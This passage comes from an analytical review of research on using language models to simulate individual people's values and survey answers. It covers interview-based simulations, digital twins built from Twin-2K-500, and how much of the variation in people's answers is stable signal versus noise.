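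Sorensen and colleagues then replaced the individual descriptions with eight general ones and assigned each person the one that fit best. This worked about as well as individual descriptions for political opinions and toxic text, but it lost much more of the information for moral judgments and hate speech. People's political opinions may largely fall into a few familiar types, while their moral judgments either don't or fall into types that the method didn't find.

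The small models in Malone and colleagues' study had no training on the task and gained about as much from demographics as from earlier positions. GPT-4o also did about equally well with either, reaching 60.6% accuracy with 50 of a person's value statements and 60.3% with demographics alone. Earlier answers probably contain more information than demographics, but a model may need training to use it.

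### Known answers and new topics

Claims of very high accuracy need careful reading because the model may already have the answers. In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of 480 people from 12 countries. They divided each person's answers to the World Values Survey into 13 topics, such as religion, migration and corruption, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a sociologist, summarise each topic and the person's demographics. A language model then read the full profile and filled in the same questionnaire as that person.

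The model got 90.8% of the answers right. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed one topic from the profile at a time and had the model predict the answers on that topic from the other 12 topics and the demographics. Accuracy fell to 57.4%.

| Topic | Topic in the profile | Topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 98.1% | 68.0% |
| Security | 98.7% | 71.2% |
| Corruption | 98.9% | 47.3% |
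| Migration | 97.4% | 47.5% |
| Economic values | 78.5% | 46.3% |
| All 13 topics | 90.8% | 57.4% |

The 33-point gap matters more than either figure. Each figure depends heavily on the questions and on the scoring, which was lenient because it counted a prediction as correct if it fell in the same range of the scale as the real answer. The gap depends on them much less, because both tests used the same people, questions and scoring rule. It mostly reflects the difference between finding an answer in a profile and inferring it from a person's other values.

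The 90.8% accuracy shows that a summary can preserve what someone has already said. That is useful for an assistant's memory, but it isn't evidence that the assistant can predict the person's views on new topics. A company could truthfully advertise 91% accuracy for an assistant that would be right only slightly more than half the time on topics its user had never mentioned.

Leaving demographics out of the profile reduced accuracy by 0.2 points when the profile covered the topic and by 2.6 points when it didn't. The model apparently relied on demographics mainly when it had no direct evidence of the person's views on the topic.

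Some of the error on missing topics was learning error. A profile that listed the person's answers as statements, in the style of Jiang and colleagues, scored 52.1%, while the summaries scored 57.4% without any new facts. But Wang and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of writing a profile, so it is unclear whether 57.4% is better than predicting the most common answer.

Removing a whole topic is also a severe test. Jiang and colleagues held back only a few questions from each topic, so their models could often use an answer to a related question. An assistant's situation will often fall between these two. For example, its information about a user may show that she goes to church every week but not whether she would want a religious funeral.

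### Asking a few well-chosen questions

An assistant could begin by asking for direct evidence of a person's values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, tested how much 25 questions help. They had 1,079 Americans read social media posts and rate how strongly each one expressed 19 values from Schwartz's theory, such as humility and tradition. People often disagreed. For example, nearly everyone might see equality in a post about invisible disabilities, but only some would also see humility.

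Epstein and colleagues chose the 25 questions by looking for disagreement. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which made 570 combinations of a post and a value. The researchers subtracted each combination's average rating from the individual ratings, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in the remaining differences. For each of the 25 largest patterns, they picked the combination that showed it most strongly. The 25 patterns accounted for 86% of the disagreement, but with only 51 people, 50 patterns are enough to account for all of it, including the noise.

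| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o trained on average ratings | 0.294 |
| The same, adjusted using the person's 25 answers | 0.334 |

The final model agreed with people considerably better than they agreed with one another, but most of that advantage came from learning the average rating, which requires no information about the individual. The 25 answers raised the correlation only from 0.294 to 0.334. Even this gain may be slightly overstated, because the model had trained on other ratings by the same people and could have used the 25 answers partly to recognise them. The study also concerned the values that people see in a post, which are not necessarily the values they hold.

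*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to people's own values, using British and American answers to the World Values Survey. Its system uses a person's previous answers to estimate how much each remaining question would reveal about the answers it has to predict. It asks the most informative question and stops when none would add much. On average, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire but kept 94% of the improvement gained from using all of a person's available answers. A standard method of adaptive testing kept at most 42%.

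Xu and colleagues also compared their system with the simpler approach of putting all of a person's answers in the prompt. When both had the full set of answers, their system was 2.6 points more accurate overall, but the two were about equal on the questions that most divided people.

A short conversation may therefore be enough to learn most of what a long standard questionnaire would reveal. But the total improvement is fairly small. Using a person's own answers instead of a stranger's raised accuracy by 8.7 points in the part of the system that infers people's values. The 94% also refers only to predicting other answers in the same survey, where many questions overlap. Once a user has told an assistant how religious she is and where she stands politically, another general question about either subject adds little. None of these questions would lead her to mention the hospice where her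 father died, which she might well bring up in a long interview about her life.

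## AI simulations built from a person's own interviews and answers

Park and colleagues held long interviews of this kind with their 1,052 American participants in the summer of 2024 and used the transcripts to simulate each of them. An AI interviewer asked the questions aloud, following a script by sociologists outside the team. It first asked people to tell the story of their lives, then asked about family, health, politics, religion and money, and finally asked what they valued most. It also made up about 82 follow-up questions per person. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each over roughly two hours.

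After the interview, participants answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire and played five games for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate a person, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about her and told it to answer each question exactly as she would. Depending on the version, the model received her interview transcript, her answers to the other survey questions, both, or only her demographic details. It never received the survey answer it was predicting.

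An interview can contain the answer to a survey question, so the researchers dropped 27 questions that closely resembled the interviewer's. For the remaining 150, the transcripts contained the answer about one time in ten and gave some basis for inferring it about four times in ten. For example, one could infer that someone who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

### What "85% as accurate" means

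The project became well known for a figure from its first version in 2024, which used the older model GPT-4o. Given the participants' interviews, GPT-4o predicted 68.85% of their survey answers correctly. Participants gave the same answers 81.25% of the time two weeks later. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.85, which is the basis for the claim in the paper's summary that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people are at repeating their own answers.

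The 85% ratio gives full credit for answers that anybody could guess, so it doesn't mean that the simulations captured 85% of what can be known about a person's views. In the 2026 figures, predicting the most common answer for everyone is right 59.3% of the time. Dividing that by the retest agreement of 79.5% gives a score of 75% without using any information about the individual. Random guessing scores 44%.

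A more informative measure starts from the baseline:

$$\text{share of the distance covered}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{baseline}}{\text{retest agreement}-\text{baseline}}$$

For the simulation given both the interview and the survey answers, this is (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about two thirds. The table compares the two measures.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the distance covered |
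|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | below zero |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Decision trees | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
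| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Demographics and the combined simulation look fairly similar on the ratio, at 76% and 92%, but on the other measure demographics cover a twentieth of the distance and the combined simulation covers two thirds.

The ratio is most misleading on questions where nearly everyone agrees. One survey question asks whether a police officer may hit a man who has said obscene things to him. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o predicted 94% of the answers correctly, which gave it a perfect ratio of 1.00. But the correlation between its predictions and people's answers was −0.01, so the predictions didn't help identify the few participants who approved.

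Even the corrected measure somewhat overstates the simulations' performance, because the accuracy ceiling for these data could be as high as 89%. If it is, the combined simulation has covered only about 45% of the distance to that ceiling, and the fine-tuned model about 54%.

Still, covering half to two thirds of the distance is far better than GPT-4o did with 200 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey. Others can't easily check part of the project's evidence, because the team hasn't released the interviews. Three of the researchers have also co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

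### What the interview adds

The interview and the survey answers were equally useful on average, but the interview was better for questions about people's work, background and how they described themselves, while the survey answers were better for questions about attitudes. Combining them improved accuracy by about three points over either one alone.

When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. With a bullet-point summary, accuracy was 68.7%, which suggests that the model relied mostly on what people said and very little on how they said it. These figures are averages over standard survey questions, so they don't show whether the model has lost a personal detail that no question covers. For example, the deleted 80% could easily include the hospice where an AI assistant's user lost her father.

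The average also hides a difference that matters for value models. Park and colleagues sorted the questions by theme and calculated Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance. A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement, and a κ of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Theme | Interview | Survey answers | Both | Same person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
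| Self-descriptions, such as happiness or class | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Political attitudes and voting | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The simulations were clearly worse at predicting people's answers to social and moral questions than facts about their lives. People were about as consistent on both kinds of question, so inconsistency can't explain the difference. A two-hour interview about someone's life reveals whether they have a job or a spouse, but it apparently reveals less about whether they think a doctor may help a dying patient end his life. The overall accuracy of 72.8% includes many of the easier factual questions, so it overstates how well the simulations predicted values.

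### Decision trees against language models

To find out how much they could learn from the survey answers without a language model, Park and colleagues trained decision trees, which sort people by a series of simple tests, such as whether someone attends church at least monthly. They added up the predictions of many small trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. For each question, they trained the trees on about 840 participants' answers to that question, then used them to predict the answers of people left out of the training.

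The trees were right 72.6% of the time, about the same as the combined simulation. The comparison is partly unequal because the simulation also had the interview. With only the survey answers, Opus 5.5 scored 69.3%, more than three points below the trees. Much as with the World Values Survey, a conventional method extracted information from people's answers that the language model did not.

But the trees need enough of other people's answers to the same question. With answers from 25 people, they got 57.6% right, which is worse than always guessing the most common answer. They needed answers from about 200 people to reach 69.8%. If a company wants to know what its users think about a question nobody has asked before, it has no answers to train trees on and doesn't know which answer is most common. A language model can make a prediction immediately.

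The language model was also much better at using the interviews. The researchers converted each transcript into a list of numbers representing its content and trained the trees on those lists. The trees scored 61.6%, no better than with five demographic details. Opus 5.5 scored 69.4% from the same transcripts.

The best predictor combined the two approaches. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, by training it further on other participants' interviews and answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2% with the same information about each person it was predicting, so at least six points of its original error were learning error. The same training with only demographic details reached 62.2%, so the training helped mainly by teaching the model to use what people had said about themselves.

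More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy. In a trial with 64 participants, Opus 5.5 scored between 72.3% and 72.4% at every level of reasoning effort and with every prompt the researchers tried. Switching from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 did raise accuracy by about four points, but simulations based on demographics gained nearly as much as those that used the interview and survey answers. If the newer model had been better at using information about individuals, the richer simulations should have gained more. The improvement more likely came from greater consistency. When the same simulation was rerun, GPT-4o gave the same answer only 79% of the time, compared with 96% for Opus 5.5. After a statistical correction for this inconsistency, the two models were indistinguishable on the survey. Goldberg's formulas had outperformed his psychologists for much the same reason.

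### Games with real money

The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did with money in five games. In one, a participant received $5 and decided how much to give to a stranger. In another, four players each received $4 and could put any amount of it into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally, so a player got back only 50 cents for each dollar she contributed. The other three were a prisoner's dilemma and each of the two roles in a trust game, in which one player sends money, the researchers triple it, and the other player decides how much to send back. Participants knew that one game would determine a bonus of up to $10.

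The table gives the average error, with each choice scaled from 0 to 1. It also gives the correlation across people within each game, averaged over the games, which shows how well a method distinguishes generous participants from selfish ones.

| Predictor | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 | not given |
| Average choice for everyone | 0.28 | none |
| Simulation from demographics | 0.27 | 0.04 |
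| Simulation from the interview | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Simulation from both | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.24 | not given |
| Same person two weeks later | 0.21 | 0.44 |

None of the simulations predicted people's choices clearly better than the average choice did. The median would be an even better constant prediction, because it gives the smallest absolute error. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on demographics, it learned to give everyone the same answer in each game, and its error of 0.25 was lower than that of every simulation. The version fine-tuned on interviews and surveys had an error of 0.24, but it also gave nearly everyone the same answer, so its score is little evidence that it captured differences between individuals.

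The 2024 paper reported a correlation of 0.66 for the games, but the difference is mostly due to how the correlation was calculated. For each person, the researchers correlated the five predicted choices with the five real ones. A model can score well this way by predicting that people tend to give more in some games than in others, even if it can't tell one person from another. The same method inflates the personality results. Correlating predicted and real scores across each person's five traits gives 0.83 for the interview simulation, while correlating them across people for each trait gives 0.56.

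In the trust and common-pot games, Opus 5.5 mostly stayed close to its default. With no information about a person, it sent half of the money in the trust game and contributed half to the pot. With both the interview and the survey answers, it sent 52% and contributed 56%, while the real participants sent 68% and contributed 74%.

### Are attitudes easier to predict than costly choices?

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how this affects their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. This is plausible, since saying that you care about strangers costs nothing, and people who say it won't necessarily hand over the $5.

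Noise is part of the reason for the poor results, because participants repeated their own choice in only 53% of games, but it isn't the main reason. Correcting for noise raises the interview simulation's correlation from 0.11 to only 0.19, compared with a corrected correlation of 0.66 for survey questions with ordered answers.

But the games differ from the survey in more than the use of real money. A player's contribution to the pot depends on what she expects three strangers to do, so a generous woman who distrusts people may contribute nothing. The games are also unlike anything most people do, whereas the survey simulations could often use the person's answer to a similar question. Every game was played for real money, so there is no hypothetical version for comparison. A better test would have the same people make the same choice twice, once for real money and once hypothetically, and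 check whether the simulations predicted the real choice less accurately.

The Dutch birth contest is also evidence against blaming cost alone. Few choices cost more than having a child, yet asking people about their plans to have children improved the predictions a great deal. Those plans were directly about what the researchers wanted to predict. An interview that never mentions giving money to strangers is much weaker evidence about how people will act in a game where they can give it.

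Success at predicting a user's opinions doesn't show that an assistant can predict what she'll pay for. A record of her past donations is probably more useful than her general views on generosity for predicting whether she would answer a charity's appeal. Park and colleagues similarly propose adding observed behaviour, such as records of people's computer use, to what people say about themselves.

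### The mega-study of digital twins

A second project tested simulations on a much wider range of questions. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, released a public dataset called Twin-2K-500, which contains the answers of over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions. Participants answered in four waves, which took about two and a half hours in total. More than half of the questions are from personality tests, and others measure cognitive ability, economic preferences and susceptibility to common biases. In a first test on held-back answers, digital twins built from the dataset were 72% accurate, or 88% of people's own retest accuracy. That test had the same weakness as the 85% figure, and nobody compared the twins with simulations built only from demographics.

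*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people's answers with those of their AI twins in 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a news article, how they felt about hiring by algorithm and how likely they were to apply for a job. After 1,784 people took part, GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, acting as each person's twin. The results appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

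Accuracy in this study is 1 minus the error as a fraction of the scale's length. If a woman answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her AI twin answers 6, the error is one step out of six and the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation across people measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
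| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points higher than random answers would achieve. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, choosing the midpoint for everyone would score exactly 75%. Simulations given a person's full set of answers were 0.2 percentage points more accurate than those given demographics, a difference that could be due to chance.

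The correlation improved more clearly, from 0.15 to 0.20. Correlation can improve even when the average error stays the same. Suppose two women rate their support for assisted dying at 3 and 7 out of 10. Demographic twins that answer 5 for both are off by two points each. Personal twins that answer 5 and 9 are just as far off, but they put the women in the right order. The correct order is some help to a company that wants to find its most receptive customers, but little help to a doctor who needs to know what one woman would say.

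Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset. The highest correlation from any setup was 0.232, from the original GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off.

### How much the 500 answers could reveal

The twins may have done poorly because they failed to use information in the participants' answers, or because the answers lacked the information needed. To find out which, Peng and colleagues trained a separate model for each outcome with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that also uses decision trees. Each model received the same 500 answers as the twins, plus the answers some other participants gave to the question it had to predict.

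XGBoost needed about 180 participants' answers to match the twins' correlation, while the language model was given none of these answers. That number is close to the roughly 200 people that Park and colleagues' tree models needed to match a simulation built from survey answers. XGBoost needed only about 75 participants' answers to match the twins' accuracy, so a language model seems to be better at predicting who will score higher than at predicting where each person falls on the scale.

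Even with 650 participants, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins made some avoidable errors, but a method trained for each outcome wasn't much better, so the 500 answers probably contained little information about these outcomes. XGBoost may also have missed patterns that only a larger sample would reveal. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the new answers, which Ahn and colleagues have estimated from the same data.

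### Distortions in the twins

Peng and colleagues identified five ways in which the twins differed from the people they represented. One was that the twins weren't individual enough. On average, their answers were 0.252 of the scale away from the person's own, but only 0.175 away from those of a model that knew nothing about the person. The twins also stereotyped, which Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes as answering like an average woman instead of an individual one. Their answers were closer to those of demographic twins than to anyone else's.

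These two findings are less damning than they sound because, as earlier sections explained, the best possible prediction stays near the group average when the available information is weak. Park and colleagues ran similar tests on their own simulations and found the opposite. Their combined simulation agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about her 64% of the time. It also agreed with her slightly more often than with a demographic simulation. Stereotyping is therefore not inevitable when a model has enough relevant information.

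The twins were also more accurate for some groups, including people with more education and higher incomes. Language models may contain more information about such people. Park and colleagues found similar gaps, but the groups with the least schooling and the lowest incomes, which their simulations predicted worst, also changed their own answers most over two weeks. Between education groups, the combined simulation's accuracy differed by 2.7 points and people's own consistency by 3.5 points. In this study's data, at least, much of the apparent bias could reflect differences in how consistently people answer.

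The remaining distortions push the answers in a particular direction, so they can't be excused as sensible caution. The twins were more trusting than the real participants, more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare and more comfortable with technology. They were less accurate on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and they seemed to prefer that answer. An assistant with this bias would treat its user as nicer than she is, and might agree on her behalf to a donation or favour that she would have refused.

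Peng and colleagues call the fifth distortion hyper-rationality. The twins' answers showed knowledge that their human counterparts lacked and fewer ordinary errors of judgment. For example, adding a third, less attractive product often changes which of two others people prefer, but it didn't affect the twins' choices in the same way. The twins showed a strong bias towards the default option in a famous experiment, but not in a new one that tested the same thing. The model was probably reproducing the famous experiment's result from its training data.

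Park and colleagues' simulations also tied people's opinions too closely to their political ideology. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 in simulations built from demographics, and 0.38 in simulations built from both the interview and the survey answers. One participant was a Republican who supported his party on immigration but also favoured abortion rights and legal marijuana. A simulation that relies too heavily on his party will tend to get his views on abortion and marijuana wrong, and those views set him apart from other Republicans.

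### Why one project did better than the other

Park and colleagues' simulations came fairly close to matching people's answers as consistently as people matched their own, while the mega-study's digital twins were barely more accurate than predictions from demographics. Some of this difference comes from how the studies scored accuracy, and a little more may come from the newer model. The most important difference is probably how closely the information about each person matched the questions the AI had to answer.

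The General Social Survey includes several related questions on each of a number of subjects, such as abortion, suicide, sex and race. The survey simulation had all of a person's answers except the ones it was predicting, so it could use their answers to related questions. If someone says that a patient with an incurable disease has a right to end her life, their view on whether a doctor may help her is much easier to guess. The mega-study's questions were about new situations that the 500 earlier questions mostly did not cover.

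An early analysis by Park and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave GPT-4o the survey, personality and game answers of 100 participants, but removed all answers in the same category as the question being predicted. Its accuracy on the survey was 76% of participants' retest agreement, compared with 71% from demographics. In the later version, which removed only the question itself, GPT-4o scored 82% from survey answers. The samples and questions weren't identical, but the same pattern appeared when researchers removed whole topics from World Values Survey profiles.

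In the same early analysis, the interviews scored 85%, better than the survey answers, but the researchers hadn't yet dropped the 27 survey questions that the interview nearly repeated, which gave the interviews an unfair advantage. A life story could well be more useful than a questionnaire on subjects the questionnaire doesn't cover. A cleaner test would interview people about their lives and then have the model predict their choices in the mega-study's new situations.

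## How much of the missed variation is noise

The mega-study's digital twins reached a correlation of 0.20 with people's answers. If those answers were mostly noise, that would be close to the best anyone could achieve, and neither longer records nor better models would help much. Ahn and colleagues investigated this with Twin-2K-500, whose participants had answered some of the questions twice, and found that most of the variation the models missed was stable.

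### The parts of an answer

A person's answer is the average answer plus her deviation from it, which is part stable signal and part noise. Ahn and colleagues divide the stable signal further into her general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people and her reactions to particular questions. The invented example below shows two people's support for three proposals, on a scale from 0 to 10.

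| Person | Proposal | Answer | Average | General tendency | Reaction to the question | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Assisted dying | 8 | 6 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Ruth | Wealth tax | 6 | 5 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Ruth | Factory farming ban | 5 | 5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ines | Assisted dying | 4 | 6 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ines | Wealth tax | 2 | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ines | Factory farming ban | 7 | 5 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

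Ruth answers 8 on assisted dying, so her deviation is +2. Her stable signal is +3, because she generally supports proposals (+1) and feels strongly about this one (+2). Noise lowered her answer by one point that day.

Researchers can calculate the averages from one round of answers, but they need a second round to estimate how much of the remaining variation is stable signal and how much is noise. If the noise in the two rounds is unrelated, only the stable signal makes a person's two deviations from the average similar, so how closely they match shows how much of the variation is stable.

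Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions with ordered answers, which 2,057 people had answered twice, usually about four weeks apart. They put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated how much each part contributes to the variance of the deviations.

| Part of the deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Reactions to particular questions | 54.8% |
| General tendency | 6.4% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

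The deviations had a standard deviation of 26 points. Noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points, roughly one step on a seven-point scale. Noise that large still leaves 61.2% of the variance stable.

People answering every question higher or lower on one occasion accounted for only 1.3 of the 38.8 percentage points of noise. The rest varied from question to question. Some of it may have been real changes of mind, as in the studies of moral dilemmas, because a view that changed permanently between the two occasions also counts as noise here.

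### Why 61.2% is the ceiling

Write a person's deviation as d = s + e, where s is stable signal and e is noise, and let g be any prediction of d. If g contains no clue about the noise, its covariance with d is the same as its covariance with s. The squared correlation between the prediction and the deviation is then

$$R^2=\mathrm{Corr}(s,g)^2\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(d)}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(d)}=0.612$$

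because no squared correlation can exceed 1. A predictor that knew everyone's stable signal exactly would reach an R² of 61.2%, or a correlation of √0.612, which is about 0.78. To do better, it would need information about the particular day, such as that Ruth had just come from a funeral.

People's two answers had a correlation of only 0.61 because both contained noise. The first answers therefore explained 37% of the variation in the second (0.61 squared). As with yes-or-no questions, a perfect model would predict someone's second answer better than her first answer does, because its prediction wouldn't contain the first answer's noise.

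### How close the predictors came

Ahn and colleagues compared the ceiling with predictions from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Toubia and colleagues had given the model each participant's earlier answers to other questions. Ahn and colleagues also tried ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty for large weights, which makes it less likely to fit chance patterns. The last column of the table is calculated from the R² and the 26-point standard deviation, assuming that each prediction has first been rescaled to fit as well as possible.

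| Predictor | R² | Correlation | Typical miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer for everyone | 0% | none | 26 |
| Language model | 5.3% | 0.23 | 25 |
| Ridge regression | 15.4% | 0.39 | 24 |
| The person's own earlier answer | 37% | 0.61 | 21 |
| Perfect knowledge of the stable signal | 61.2% | 0.78 | 16 |

The language model captured about 9% of what a perfect predictor could, and ridge regression captured about 25%. As in earlier comparisons, the regression did better partly because it was trained on other participants' answers to the same question.

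The language model's small R² was not due to chance. The best twins in the mega-study reached 4.4%, and when Ahn and colleagues reassigned each participant's predictions to somebody else 10,000 times, the R² never rose above 0.04%. But this R² is a squared correlation, which ignores errors in the average and spread of the predictions, so a model can have a positive R² and still be less accurate than giving everyone the average answer. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed Toubia and colleagues' accuracy test, the twins were 89% as accurate as people's own retest answers, and giving everyone the average answer was 93% as accurate.

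A person's earlier answer recovered 58% of their stable reactions to particular questions, while the language model recovered about 10%. For people's general tendencies, the figures were 88% and 32%. The earlier answer falls short of 100% mainly because it contains noise. Stable reactions to particular questions account for 54.8 points of the variance, and noise that varies by question accounts for 37.5, so a single answer should recover about 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5), or 59%, of those reactions. Averaging two earlier answers would halve the noise and raise this to about 74%.

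Asking someone the actual question once was therefore far more useful than giving the language model hundreds of their answers to other questions. An assistant facing an important decision could ask its user directly and, if the decision can wait, ask again a few weeks later.

### Reactions to particular questions are not all quirks

The question-specific part is about 8.5 times as large as the general tendency, but a person's question-specific deviations can still be related to each other. Suppose a left-wing voter rates a wealth tax three points above average and looser gun laws three points below. Her general tendency is zero, so both deviations count as question-specific, even though her politics explains them both. A model could predict much of this part from a few well-chosen facts about a person.

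The ratio also depends on which questions the researchers group together. The general tendency is a person's average deviation across all of them, so if the questions mix opinions with unrelated puzzles, the deviations will mostly cancel out. When Ahn and colleagues analysed ten questions about support for government policies as a separate group, the general tendency rose from 6.4% to 18.9% of the variance, and the question-specific part was only about three times as large as that tendency.

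### Policies compared with other questions

Those ten policy questions come closest to value judgments among the 49. According to *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), the repeated part of Twin-2K-500 consists of 16 classic tasks on biases in judgment and one pricing study. In one task, participants rated their own support for the policies and then estimated what percentage of the public supported each one. Ahn and colleagues calculated results separately for the support ratings, the estimates and the other 29 questions, and each figure is a percentage of the variance in deviations within its set.

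| Questions | Noise | Question-specific signal | Recovered by the language model | Recovered by an earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 25.3 | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimated public support for them | 47.2 | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| The other 29 questions | 47.7 | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The language model recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific signal in people's support for policies, but less than 1% of it in the other 29 questions. Noise can't explain the difference, since both sets of questions had similar amounts of stable signal, meaning lasting differences between people.

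The likely reason is that the records are useful for predicting answers to one kind of question and not the other. A person's background and economic preferences are related to whether she supports a policy, but probably much less to how she responds to a puzzle designed to expose a bias. This is an inference, because Ahn and colleagues didn't vary the records to test it. The gap between the first two rows also can't be attributed entirely to the difference between one's own views and other people's, because participants rated their own support on a five-point scale but gave the public's as a percentage.

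For value models, the policy figures are a better guide than the overall ones, and they are more encouraging. About 75% of the variance was stable, so a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.86. Even a small, older model captured a substantial part of that stable variance.

### Fine-tuning made answers more varied but less personal

Language models' predictions usually vary less than people's answers do, and training can widen their spread without making them more accurate. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' answers to the original Twin-2K-500 questions, then tested it on the mega-study's new ones. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the question-specific signal it recovered fell from 4.3% of the variance to 1.7%, and its averages moved further from the human averages.

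Answers can become more varied without becoming more accurate about individuals. Randomly reassigning real answers among the people who gave them would leave the spread unchanged, but the answers would no longer contain any information about each person.

Another result suggests why the training didn't help. A model trained on 170 social science experiments had an R² of 7.6% on those experiments and 0.7% on 40 others from the same collection. GPT-4o-mini, without that training, scored 1.8% on the 40. The training apparently taught the model about particular questions without making it better at inferring a person's views on unfamiliar ones.

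That would also explain why fine-tuning helped so much in Park and colleagues' study, where the model trained on the same questions it later had to predict. Toubia and colleagues' result is harder to interpret. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 participants' records, the question-specific signal it recovered fell from 5.7% to 0.5%. They didn't report which participants they used or exactly what the training rewarded, so the way they trained it may have caused the drop.

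### Why the results on the General Social Survey were better

Park and colleagues came much closer to the ceiling. After correction for noise, their combined simulation's answers correlated with people's own at 0.74 on questions with ordered answers and 0.82 on yes-or-no questions. The same correction, dividing by 0.78, raises the Twin-2K-500 correlation from 0.23 to only 0.29. Squaring these correlations suggests that the combined simulation captured more than half of the stable differences between people, compared with about 9% for the twins.

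Some of that gap comes from differences in statistical method. Park and colleagues used latent correlations, which estimate how closely two sets of answers would agree if people could answer on a continuous scale instead of choosing from a few options. These are usually higher than ordinary correlations. Park and colleagues also averaged over questions, whereas Ahn and colleagues pooled all the answers. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.29 and 0.74.

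A newer language model isn't the main reason either. Even with the older GPT-4o, Park and colleagues' combined simulation got 68.3% of the survey answers right, nine points better than guessing the most common answer. In the mega-study, the full-record versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had R² values of 2.2% and 2.8%, both lower than GPT-4.1's best. Ahn and colleagues had no predictions from a 2026 model, so a current one might do better, but these comparisons give little reason to expect it to close the gap.

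The kind of question matters much more. Park and colleagues used the same model and the same interviews throughout, but obtained corrected correlations of 0.70 for yes-or-no survey questions, 0.61 for personality traits, and only 0.19 for the economic games. The differences must come from what the model had to predict and how much information the interviews contained about it.

The large difference between policy questions and other questions in Twin-2K-500 also supports the earlier explanation that the General Social Survey simulations did better because their information was more closely related to the questions.

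This is an inference from separate studies. Neither team ran its model on the other's questions, and the studies used different participants and scoring methods. A direct test would give one model both sets of questions, first with closely related answers in the prompt and then without them.

### Noise by topic

The amount of noise also varies among moral and political topics. Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency with older estimates by Hout and Hastings, who used panels of people interviewed for the General Social Survey three times at two-year intervals.

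A third interview helps to separate noise from lasting change. Suppose ρ is the share of the variation in answers that isn't noise, and τ is the correlation between people's true views at one interview and the next. The correlation between neighbouring interviews is then ρτ. If views drift at a steady rate, the correlation between the first and the last is ρτ². Squaring the first number and dividing by the second leaves ρ:

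$$\frac{(\rho\tau)^2}{\rho\tau^2}=\rho$$

With only two interviews, ρ and τ can't be estimated separately, so the Twin-2K-500 estimate counts lasting changes as noise. The table gives some of the averages by topic.

| Topic | Correlation over two weeks | Share that isn't noise, older panels |
|---|---|---|
| Religious identity and beliefs | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Suicide | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Sex, sexuality and abortion | 0.90 | 0.82 |
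| Guns, laws, crime and police | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Public spending | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gender and family | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Race and immigration | 0.70 | 0.57 |

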